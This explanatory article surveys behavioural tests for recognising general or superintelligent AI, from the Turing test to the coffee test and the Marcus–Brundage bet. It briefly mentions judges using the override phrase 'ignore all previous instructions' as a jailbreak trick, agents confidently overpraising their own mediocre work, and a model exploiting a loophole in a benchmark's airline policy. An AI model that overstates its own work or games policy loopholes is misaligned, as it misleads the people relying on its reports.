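# Behavioural tests for recognising general or superintelligent AI

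## What must a test of general or superhuman ability specify?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth and level of ability of a capable human. Researchers have never agreed on a more precise definition. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. For more than seventy years, people have proposed practical tests for recognising such machines, including holding a conversation, making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, earning a million dollars, doing a person's job, learning a game without instructions, and solving a problem that people have tried and failed to solve.

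The term AGI is newer than the oldest of these tests. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper for systems that could rival the human brain and replace human intelligence in almost any operation. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). Its meaning has since changed. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while today's systems still lack essential faculties by others.

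The drift began to matter in September 2026, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI and left users to decide whether its new model, GPT-6 Astra, met the definition, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. According to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared days later that Astra was AGI without mentioning the criterion he had offered in March, the creation of a billion-dollar company. Neither man provided a test that an outsider could run.

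### Judging by behaviour

A behavioural criterion classifies a system by what it does under stated conditions, regardless of how it was built or whether it is conscious. Burnell and colleagues give the usual reason for this approach, which is that an evaluator who looks only at what a system accomplishes can stay neutral about the mechanism inside. The same criterion can then cover a language model, a robot or a design nobody has thought of yet.

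A test must explicitly exclude consciousness because people keep bringing it into discussions of AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence or are asking whether the system has a soul. A behavioural test cannot settle whether a system has a soul. The dispute over whether such tests even measure intelligence is about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

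The system under test is usually an agent rather than a model alone. An agent is an AI model that takes actions over many steps with tools such as a browser, a computer or a bank account, but the term has no standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) show in *Defining AI Agents*. OpenAI defines agents by whether they accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic defines them by whether the model directs its own processes and tool use. A program that follows a fixed script without supervision arguably fits OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

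A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. Changing the harness can change the result, so a score applies to a model in a particular harness. Engineers at Anthropic found that their model Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not perform strongly on long tasks when the harness only condensed the record of earlier work. The model needed a harness that cleared the record and passed handoff notes to a fresh agent. Burnell and colleagues admit that crediting a model with gains from its harness is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because developers often keep the components secret and the components may be hard to separate.

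Many tests are benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark supplies only part of a criterion, and whoever interprets the score must supply the rest.

### The six parts of a criterion

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that calling a system general is neither true nor false until the speaker specifies a pool of tasks and how often each kind comes up, a measure of performance, a pass mark and a budget of resources. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds more gaps in current definitions: which humans the system is compared with, how much autonomy it is allowed and who certifies the result. Together these give six things that a test must specify: the task or the pool it comes from, the comparator, the autonomy allowed, the resources, the judge and the threshold.

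Small changes to the pool of tasks can change a test's verdict. Suppose the pass mark is 95% and a system answers every question correctly except those about spatial layout, which it always gets wrong. It passes if spatial questions make up 4% of the pool but fails if they make up 6%. Majumdar proves more generally that an arbitrarily small shift in the mix of tasks can undo a claim to generality. Aguilera Briones warns that whoever makes the claim can engineer the verdict if they also pick the tasks.

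The largest choice about the pool is whether to include physical work. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describes AGI as able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that a definition without physical tasks such as locomotion is not general.

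A test must specify its comparator, the person, group or organisation it compares the AI with. "Human" is too broad. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would get the same instructions and tools as the AI. They would then report what share of the sample the AI beats on each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention. Beating half the sample on all ten is much easier than beating 99% of it, but either result could be called "human-level".

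*What is AGI?*, published in 2013 by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considered giving machines a vocational exam for every job on a fixed list. It conceded that probably no single human could pass them all. A machine that passed would therefore have matched a whole workforce, which is a much higher standard than matching one worker.

A test for superintelligence needs an even larger comparison group, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually exact one. It describes a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time. The technology is limited to that of 2010 because humans with unlimited technology could first build a superintelligence and have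 it do the work, so no machine could ever beat them. The system must win on virtually all tasks, so AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does not qualify, even though it is superhuman at that task.

Autonomy is the degree to which a system completes a task without human decisions, corrections or hidden help. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 transfer some old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. He told Roytburg that the model finished the task, but that he spent three hours "babysitting" it. The model would pass a test that permits supervision but fail one that requires it to save Halperin's time. Aguilera Briones accepts either rule, but a definition that doesn't specify one is unusable because a judge cannot tell whether work done with human prompting counts.

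Resources are the time, money, tools and attempts that the system may use. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events, which becomes a test of searching if the system has a web browser. The number of attempts matters because a model's output varies from run to run, so Anthropic's guidance on evaluating agents uses several "trials" of each task. If the trials are independent, a system with a 30% chance of success on each has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The 97% figure describes the system's usefulness if someone can tell which attempt succeeded; otherwise, the 30% figure does.

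A test can also count training data among the resources a system uses. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the entire internet. A test could turn this apparent complaint about architecture into a behavioural condition by capping how much the system may read before the test begins.

The judge may be a person, a panel or software, but it should not be the system under test. Engineers at Anthropic report that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when a human observer can see that it is mediocre. Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. Aguilera Briones holds that the public needs to know if a judge profits from the verdict, though this does not necessarily make the judge wrong.

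A test must also specify a threshold and how to treat uneven performance. Majumdar sets out two ways of turning many scores into one. The simpler measure is the average, E[Π], over the whole pool of tasks, where Π is the score on a task. The stricter one fixes a tolerated share of bad results, δ, and takes the highest mark θ for which the probability of scoring at least θ is 1 − δ or more. If a system scores 100 on nine tasks out of ten and zero on the tenth, its average is 90, but with δ at 5% its score on the stricter measure is zero. An employer might use the average to choose a brainstorming assistant but would want the stricter measure to choose a pharmacist.

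### "It can do any job a human can"

That sentence specifies half a comparator and almost nothing else. A hypothetical office agent shows how much the missing parts matter. It completes 95% of single assignments to the standard of a typical employee, and its failures are random. Two employers fill in the sentence as follows.

| Part | Single-assignment version | Whole-week version |
|---|---|---|
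| Pool | Separate assignments from a published list of desk jobs | Working weeks from the same jobs, each a chain of 20 assignments in which one uncorrected mistake spoils the result |
| Comparator | A typical employee in that job | The same |
| Autonomy | A person writes a brief for every assignment | No human input after Monday morning |
| Resources | Ordinary office software, normal hours, one attempt | The same |
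| Judge | Managers who do not know whether a person or a machine did the work | The same managers, who see only Friday's result |
| Threshold | Acceptable work on 90% of assignments | Acceptable work in 90% of weeks |

The agent passes the single-assignment version because its success rate is 95% and the required rate is 90%. It fails the whole-week version badly because its chance of completing twenty assignments in a row without error is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An employee with the same error rate would also fail unless she noticed her mistakes and fixed them before Friday. Only the whole-week version tests this ability to notice and fix mistakes.

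Both employers also used the word "any" loosely. If they added plumbing and nursing to the list, an agent without a body would fail those jobs because it could not do the physical work.

### Two kinds of error

Even a complete criterion can give the wrong answer. A system may pass without the ability the test was meant to reveal (a false pass) or fail despite having it (a false fail).

Exams written for people are a common source of false passes. Mitchell told Scientific American that tests such as the bar exam do not distinguish a machine that regurgitates its training data from one that can learn and reason flexibly. A person who does well on these exams can usually do related things in the world, but a machine with the same score may not be able to.

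Anthropic describes an apparent false fail. In a benchmark problem about booking a flight, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and came up with a better solution for the customer than the test's designers had in mind. The scoring rule counted this as a failure. That was a false fail if the test was about serving customers, but an airline that wanted to know whether the agent would keep to the spirit of its policy might think the mark was fair.

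Making a test harder usually leads to fewer false passes but more false fails, so the right difficulty depends on how harmful each error is. Let F be the harm from a false pass, M the harm from a false fail, and p the probability that the system has the ability. Declaring a pass has the lower expected harm whenever p is greater than F / (F + M). This threshold is 10% if a false fail is nine times as harmful as a false pass, and 90% if a false pass is nine times as harmful as a false fail.

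A warning test belongs near the low end because its users want to act before a dangerous system is in wide use. Aguilera Briones accepts that such a test can rationally tolerate false alarms. Strict definitions of AGI serve this purpose poorly because, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out, a system that cannot fold clothes or drive a car may not count as AGI and still threaten national security. The paper proposes dropping the general label and watching for particular abilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research.

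Forecasters can tolerate either error if its rate stays constant, because they need a trend. A flawed pool of tasks that stays the same for five years is more useful to them than a better pool that changes every year.

Contracts and regulations need a yes-or-no result that independent evaluators would agree on, because payments or legal duties depend on it. Whether a false positive or a false negative does more harm depends on which side of the contract a party is on, so the parties have good reason to agree on the judge and the threshold before anyone knows the result. Lawmakers have a harder task. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all the definitions of AGI at once.

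For a scientific claim that a system has some general ability, a false pass is normally a worse mistake than a false failure, because other researchers will build on the result. Burnell and colleagues therefore insist on private test questions that no developer has seen, and on stating the uncertainty around every score. A paper claiming that machines cannot do something risks a false failure instead, since a poor harness or a single unlucky trial could have caused it.

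## How have the oldest proposed tests fared?

None of the oldest well-known tests came with a full set of rules. Alan Turing, Steve Wozniak and Ben Goertzel each described a task, and later experimenters had to choose the time limit, the judges and how much help the machine could have. Those choices account for much of the disagreement about which machines have passed.

### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing set aside the question "Can machines think?" as too vague and described a parlour game instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as when the game was played between a man and a woman.

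The pass mark is therefore a comparison between two error rates, so applying it also requires running the man-woman game, which hardly anyone has done. Many people instead quote a pass mark of 30% of judges fooled after five minutes. That figure comes from later in the paper, where Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questions. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of models that impersonate particular people, points out that this prediction was never the criterion.

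A pass seemed decisive because Turing assumed that an interrogator could question the machine on almost any field of human endeavour. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum, 34957 + 70764. The sample answer to the sum comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong by 100. To pass, a machine has to hide how good it is at arithmetic.

Turing conceded that his imitation game was weighted against machines, because a machine might think in a very unhuman way and lose. He accepted this flaw because he thought a win would still be convincing. Later critics disputed that. The philosopher Ned Block, for example, argued that a machine could in principle pass by looking up stored replies.

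### Looser rules

The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, gave a bronze medal to the most humanlike chatbot entered. Its sessions lasted from 5 to 25 minutes, according to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025). No program won the $100,000 gold medal or the silver medal, which required fooling half the judges in a three-player game. According to MIRI, winning gold would probably have required interpreting sound and pictures during a 30-minute conversation.

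In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman persuaded about a third of the judges at another contest that it was human, and news reports announced that it had passed the Turing test. The organisers had treated Turing's prediction as a pass mark. The programmers had also presented the chatbot as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its gaps in knowledge and poor English. *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*, by the psychologist Gary Marcus in Scientific American, reprints a conversation in which the chatbot answered "Something between 2 and 4" and changed the subject when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has.

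Online versions of Turing's test often dropped the third player. In *Human or Not?*, a game that about 1.5 million people played, each player chatted with one partner for two minutes and guessed whether it was a person. Players identified the chatbots 60% of the time. Players could also pretend to be chatbots, which would have been pointless under Turing's rules.

A judge who talks to only one partner has no real person to compare it with and must rely on an unreliable mental picture of how people write. In the two-player experiment reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), judges recognised real people as human only 66% of the time, and they judged the best version of GPT-4 to be human 49.7% of the time. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules for turning a user's words back into questions, was judged human more often than GPT-3.5.

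### Passing with three players

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) restored the third player in an experiment they first reported in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each person played eight rounds of up to five minutes, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator messaged a person and an AI at the same time on a split screen, then had to pick the person.

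The AI models received one of two sets of instructions. The plain version told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and added some background, such as recent news. The persona version also told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. ELIZA took part as a check, since interrogators who were guessing would have chosen it as the human half the time.

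| AI witness | Undergraduates chose it as the human | Online participants chose it as the human | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with a persona to be the human, over the real person, in nearly three games out of four, significantly more often than chance. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each witness with their own expectations of people and of AI, and a model can fit those expectations better than a real stranger does. The model was also told to play a slangy nineteen-year-old, while the human witnesses had no coaching and might have done better with similar instructions.

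Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. The researchers had chosen the persona after trying five prompts and seven models, so they deserve some of the credit for the pass. They reply that every program needs some instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model. This is a fair defence of the claim that the system can pass, but a weaker one of the claim that the model would pass without such instructions. Bergen drew the same distinction in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

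A newer model needed less coaching. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT 5.2 the game description their human players had read and had it write its own role instructions (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026). The games were in Finnish, and the researchers expected the model to fail. Models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. In an earlier study, even second-generation Finnish Somalis had found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

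The judges picked the human in 17 of the 36 games, picked the machine in 16 and were undecided in three. Segersven and Henttonen had defined a pass in advance as a result that did not differ significantly from chance, so the model passed. But that rule is lenient in a study of only 36 games, because the result is also compatible with judges who would be right about twice as often as they were wrong. The software also helped the model by telling it to match the length of the human's reply.

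### Time, judges and the man-woman game

Temtsin and colleagues ran 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo and 37 between a man and a woman, all without a time limit. Interrogators identified the machine in 36 of its 37 games, which lasted 14 minutes on average. The team suspects that short time limits explain why other researchers have reported passes.

Their data give this explanation little support, because game length did not significantly predict whether the interrogator was right. The choice of model and prompt seems at least as likely a cause. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and its prompt required formal answers of no more than two sentences, whereas the successful persona used slang.

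The man-woman games are the more valuable part of the study because they provide the benchmark Turing asked for. The man fooled the interrogator in 21 of 37 games, or 57%. GPT-4.5's 73% is well above that, but the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people in different countries, and 37 games is a small sample.

Jones and Bergen tested the effect of time directly by repeating their experiment with games of exactly 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5, which interrogators chose as the human in 59% of games. ELIZA's rate fell to 17%. LLaMa is the only model that played games of both lengths with the same persona and the same kind of online participant. Its rate fell from 65% to 56%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

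Longer conversations made older models easier to detect. In *X-TURING* (2024), GPT-4's average pass rate peaked at 51.9% after three turns, then fell as the dialogue went on. But *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which asked people to tell simulated group discussions from real ones, found no significant overall effect of length.

A game's length is a poor measure of how closely the judge questioned the players. The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the typical judge asked only five questions. In the 15-minute American games, the typical conversation contained 22 messages.

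The judges' questions matter more than Turing may have expected. In the five-minute experiment, 61% of games included small talk, while only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. These tricks may work, or sharper judges may have happened to use them. Undergraduates did better than online participants, perhaps because they could ask about campus life, but knowing more about language models did not reliably help.

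Many Finnish judges looked for slang and missing punctuation, but verdicts based on language were wrong more often than right. Questions about memories, tastes and feelings worked somewhat better. Segersven had seen a similar weakness in an earlier test among rock climbers, where the model could use the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear.

When American interrogators judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something, they were often right. To pass, a model that can answer research-level questions therefore has to appear much less knowledgeable than it is. Bergen now says the Turing test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness."

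The passes also apply only to typed conversation. Turing excluded voices so that tone would not give a player away. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken dialogue. In English, judges thought the best system was a person only 38% of the time, compared with 87% for human speakers.

### The Kurzweil-Kapor bet

*Bet 1* (2002), between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, calls for a much longer interrogation. Kapor wins if no machine passes the Turing test by the end of 2029, and the outcome determines which charity receives the $20,000 stake.

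Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours per candidate, or 24 hours in total. At least two of the judges must call the computer human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. A committee chooses the judges and writes the detailed procedures. It has one representative from each side and a third member to represent the middle ground.

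No published experiment has used interviews nearly that long, so the passes described above do not settle the bet. The small panel is a weakness because a crude program could fool most of the judges by luck. A program with a 23% chance of fooling each judge, independently of the others, would fool at least two out of three about 13% of the time. A session includes at least three such trials, and the rules do not specify how many the computer must win. If one were enough, the program's chance of meeting this requirement would rise to about 35%, although the ranking requirement would then eliminate some of these lucky results.

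The bet's page listed no winner in April 2026, and no report of a settlement has appeared since. Barnett (2020) posted the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* on the forecasting site Metaculus, using these rules. In October 2025, forecasters there gave an AI an 85% chance of passing.

### Coffee in a strange kitchen

The coffee test began as a prediction by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. He told PC World in July 2007 that nobody would ever build a robot that could enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. MIRI traces the idea from that remark to a 2011 paper by Adams and colleagues, and then to Goertzel and colleagues, who suggested it in 2012 as a possible working definition of AGI. In their version, a robot must "go into an average American house and figure out how to make coffee". It has to find the machine and the coffee and work out what the buttons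 do.

The test seemed hard to cheat because engineers cannot program a robot for a kitchen they have never seen. In a 2013 essay, MIRI guessed that it was harder than the Turing test, but warned that such guesses can overlook shortcuts. Google had got its driverless cars to work partly by mapping almost every road in advance, which the writer admitted he might not have thought of. A robot with a scan of the kitchen, or hours of practice on the same coffee machine, would have a similar advantage.

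Goertzel's wording also doesn't specify the number of houses, the time allowed or whether a person may control the robot remotely. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried 1X's humanoid household robot NEO in October 2025, a human operator controlled it during every chore she saw.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has shown the two halves of the coffee test separately. In November 2025 it reported that one of its robots had made espresso drinks for 13 hours. That is impressive evidence of reliability, but the robot had trained for the job on a professional espresso machine, so it did not have to figure out an unfamiliar kitchen.

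The company got better evidence in April 2025, when it tested robots running its π0.5 model in homes that were not in the training data. The robots did chores such as moving dishes to the sink and putting things away in drawers, although they made mistakes. As in the coffee test, they had to recognise unfamiliar objects and cope with a new layout. But they did not have to figure out how an unknown appliance worked, and a person told them which chore to do.

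Neither demonstration counts as a pass, and both are more than a year old in a fast-moving field. A convincing trial would use houses chosen by someone other than the robot's maker, allow no remote control and count every attempt. The type of coffee machine would also matter, since a capsule machine may need only a pod, water and one button.

The claims in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was AGI did not rest on any such trial. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists the coffee test among researchers' proposals and notes that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities they cover. Astra would need a robot body to take the coffee test. If it then dropped the cup, the gripper might be at fault, so a failure would be weak evidence about its general intelligence.

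### The robot college student

In 2012, Goertzel proposed recognising a robot as an AGI once it could enrol at an ordinary university, "take classes in the same way as humans, and get its degree". MIRI ranked this test as harder than the coffee test but easier than the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson's employment test, which requires machines to be able to do people's ordinary jobs.

The proposal is attractive because a university already supplies most of what a test needs. It has varied tasks, a pass mark and other students to compare the machine with. Dozens of teachers act as judges over several years, and most of them are not trying to prove anything about machines. A student also has to learn material during the course, which seems to rule out a system that only starts with a large store of answers.

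Passing exams has turned out to be the easiest part of general intelligence to achieve without the rest. In 2017, Scientific American published Marcus's article alongside a survey of possible replacements for the Turing test, one of which was to give machines ordinary school exams. At the time, Aristo, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, averaged 75% on fourth-grade science exams, but only on multiple-choice questions without diagrams. Oren Etzioni, who ran the institute, said no program could get above 60% on an eighth-grade science test.

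The AGI Society reports that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. With tools, it scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. This performance is far beyond what most degrees require, at least in mathematics.

AI has passed real university exams too. In a study published in 2024, researchers at the University of Reading secretly submitted GPT-4's answers to unsupervised psychology exams under the names of invented students. The markers failed to notice 94% of them, and the AI's marks were on average about half a grade boundary higher than those of real students. Because the markers did not know that some answers came from AI, the study is unusually good evidence about the quality of the written work. But people gave GPT-4 the questions and handed in its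 answers, and it did not have to attend lectures or remember what a tutor had said months earlier.

Robots have enrolled in and attended universities, though mostly as curiosities. Bina48, a talking robot head, completed one undergraduate course on the philosophy of love at Notre Dame de Namur University in California in 2017. In July 2025 the Shanghai Theatre Academy admitted a humanoid robot, Xueba 01, to a doctoral programme in drama and film. Enrolment alone shows little about a robot's ability, because a university can admit any robot it chooses.

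No AI appears to have passed Goertzel's test by earning a degree under the same requirements as human students. This may be partly because universities expect applicants to be people and treat AI-written coursework as misconduct. A capable system could therefore fail the test because no university would admit it.

An online degree would be a fairer version of the test now, since an agent could attend without a body. Over three or four years, the agent would have to choose its courses, meet deadlines, work with other students and use the criticism of one essay to improve the next, without anyone restarting it when it lost track. Exam scores give almost no evidence about whether an agent could do all this.

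## Why is passing one hard task weak evidence, and do lists of tasks help?

Melanie Mitchell's warning about bar exams applies to any single hard task. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and mastering a hard subject requires them to read, plan and remember. But a machine may have learned only the hard skill, so a pass can mislead even when nobody has cheated and no answers have leaked.

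For decades people treated chess as a proxy for thinking, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and that it might get bored with the game and ask to talk about poetry. In 1997 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue, a machine that could not hold a conversation. It examined some 200 million chess positions a second on chips made for the purpose.

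Language models later had the opposite weakness. They could discuss poetry at length but still lost at chess to the Atari 2600, a games console from 1977. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* places this weakness in the recent past.

Winograd schemas were a useful test for a shorter time. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed them in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Grammar doesn't settle which, so the right answer seemed to require knowledge of how objects behave. The best program at a 2016 contest got 58%, not far above guessing. By 2019, language models trained on enormous amounts of text and then on similar puzzles were scoring above 90%, but they still made elementary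 mistakes about the physical world. Two of the test's designers co-wrote a 2023 paper declaring it defeated.

Researchers used to call such problems "AI-complete", meaning that only a machine with general intelligence could solve them. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists computer vision, language understanding and driving as other fields where AI made great progress, although few people now consider the best systems of that period generally intelligent.

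### What a pass is worth

Suppose an evaluator thinks, before any test, that a system has a 20% chance of being general. She expects 90% of general systems and 5% of other systems to pass the test. Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 would be general, and 180 of those would pass. Of the other 800, 40 would pass. General systems would account for 180 of the 220 passes, so a pass should raise her estimate from 20% to about 82%.

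Now suppose developers learn how to train for this one task, so that 60% of the systems that are not general can pass it, even though it is still as hard for people as before. Those systems would produce 480 passes instead of 40. General systems would account for 180 of the 660 passes, so a pass would raise her belief only to about 27%.

The calculation depends on the ratio between the two pass rates:

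odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | general) / P(pass | not general)

The evaluator starts with odds of 1 to 4. The ratio is 18 without the special training and 1.5 with it. The formula does not include how hard people find the task, although that difficulty is usually what makes a pass impressive. Arithmetic is hard for people too, and DeepLearning.AI's *AGI Progress Report* compares the superhuman abilities of language models with those of a calculator.

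The special training weakens a failure as evidence less than it weakens a pass. If the system fails, the evaluator's belief falls to about 3% in the original case and about 6% after the special training, because she expects general systems to pass nine times out of ten in both. These figures depend heavily on that expectation, which is wrong for some of the tests described below.

Nobody has a sample of non-general systems from which to measure their pass rate. An evaluator can only look for clues: whether a specialised program has already done the task, whether the developer trained for it, and whether the system can do neighbouring tasks that nobody trained it for. Similarly, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) thought the model's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, was impressive but no proof of AGI, since nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust the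 underlying ability was.

### Ten tasks and a bet

One remedy is to demand many different passes. The best-known list comes from a bet that Gary Marcus, a sceptic about current AI, made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, named ten tasks:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
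2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about it, including questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without obvious hallucinations.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
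7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.
10. Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. Those odds make sense for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is about 91% or better. Marcus warns readers not to infer his own beliefs from the odds.

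Marcus and Brundage anticipated several problems with single tests. Ten completely separate systems would not count, though developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree, just as a human screenwriter has normally seen a few films. Judges acceptable to both sides must decide whether each task is feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so a task can count even if no company has attempted it. The bet also excludes physical tasks, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result does not depend on advances in hardware.

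When Astra came out in September 2026, Marcus wrote that, to his knowledge, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He is a party to the bet, and the judges have not published a ruling. His verdict already looked harsh on task 10, and within days it looked harsh on task 9 too. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra had then turned the solution into a computer-checked proof.

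Formalising a proof like that is probably harder than most of what task 10 requires. The bet's clarified rule requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, but only papers that rely on results already in the formal libraries. Task 9 is more arguable. Navier–Stokes was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and the judges would have to decide whether solving it shifted a paradigm.

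The evidence on video games is mixed. In August 2026, *Import AI 469* (Clark, 2026) discussed DiG-bench, a test in which AI models have to discover how games work. On Tier 7 they succeeded 20% of the time, while individual humans managed 100%. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected AI to reach human level on the test by the middle of 2027. Astra appeared a few weeks later, and an enthusiast had it play through Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game. According to OODA Loop, it finished in about 24 hours at a nominal cost of $571. This shows that Astra can navigate and act in a game for a whole day. It is much weaker evidence that Astra could master a new game in an afternoon, because Portal dates from 2007 and the internet is full of guides to it.

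For the remaining seven tasks, nobody appears to have published a trial under the bet's conditions. Agents can write programs longer than 10,000 lines, obituaries and legal briefs, but one good example cannot show that they meet conditions worded with "reliably" or "without". A fair trial of task 5 would need dozens of briefs and a lawyer to look up every citation. On the public evidence, task 10 is probably feasible already, tasks 4 and 9 are debatable, and Brundage is still far from eight.

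### Metaculus's two lists

Metaculus uses shorter lists with more measurable items. One of its questions is about when a "weakly general" AI will appear, and another, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), sets a stricter standard. Each has four conditions, and a system must meet all of them.

| List | Condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Pass a Turing test of the standard required for the Loebner silver medal | GPT-4.5 fooled most interrogators in five-minute games, but Metaculus expects well-informed, adversarial judges |
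| Weak | Score 90% on a version of the Winograd test on which people also score 90% | Specially trained models have done it |
| Weak | Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | GPT-4 scored high enough in 2023 |
| Weak | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, from the screen alone, after less than 100 hours of play | No known pass |
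| Strong | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, before judges who try to expose the machine | No published trial |
| Strong | Assemble a 1:8 scale model car by following human-readable instructions | No known pass |
| Strong | Average 90% on a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each | Leading models have averaged over 90% since 2024 |
| Strong | Solve 90% of a set of programming problems at job-interview level | Very likely within reach, but developers rarely report it |

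In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, counted three of the four weak conditions as met and only the Atari game as unmet, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with passing the Winograd test and GPT-4 with passing the SAT.

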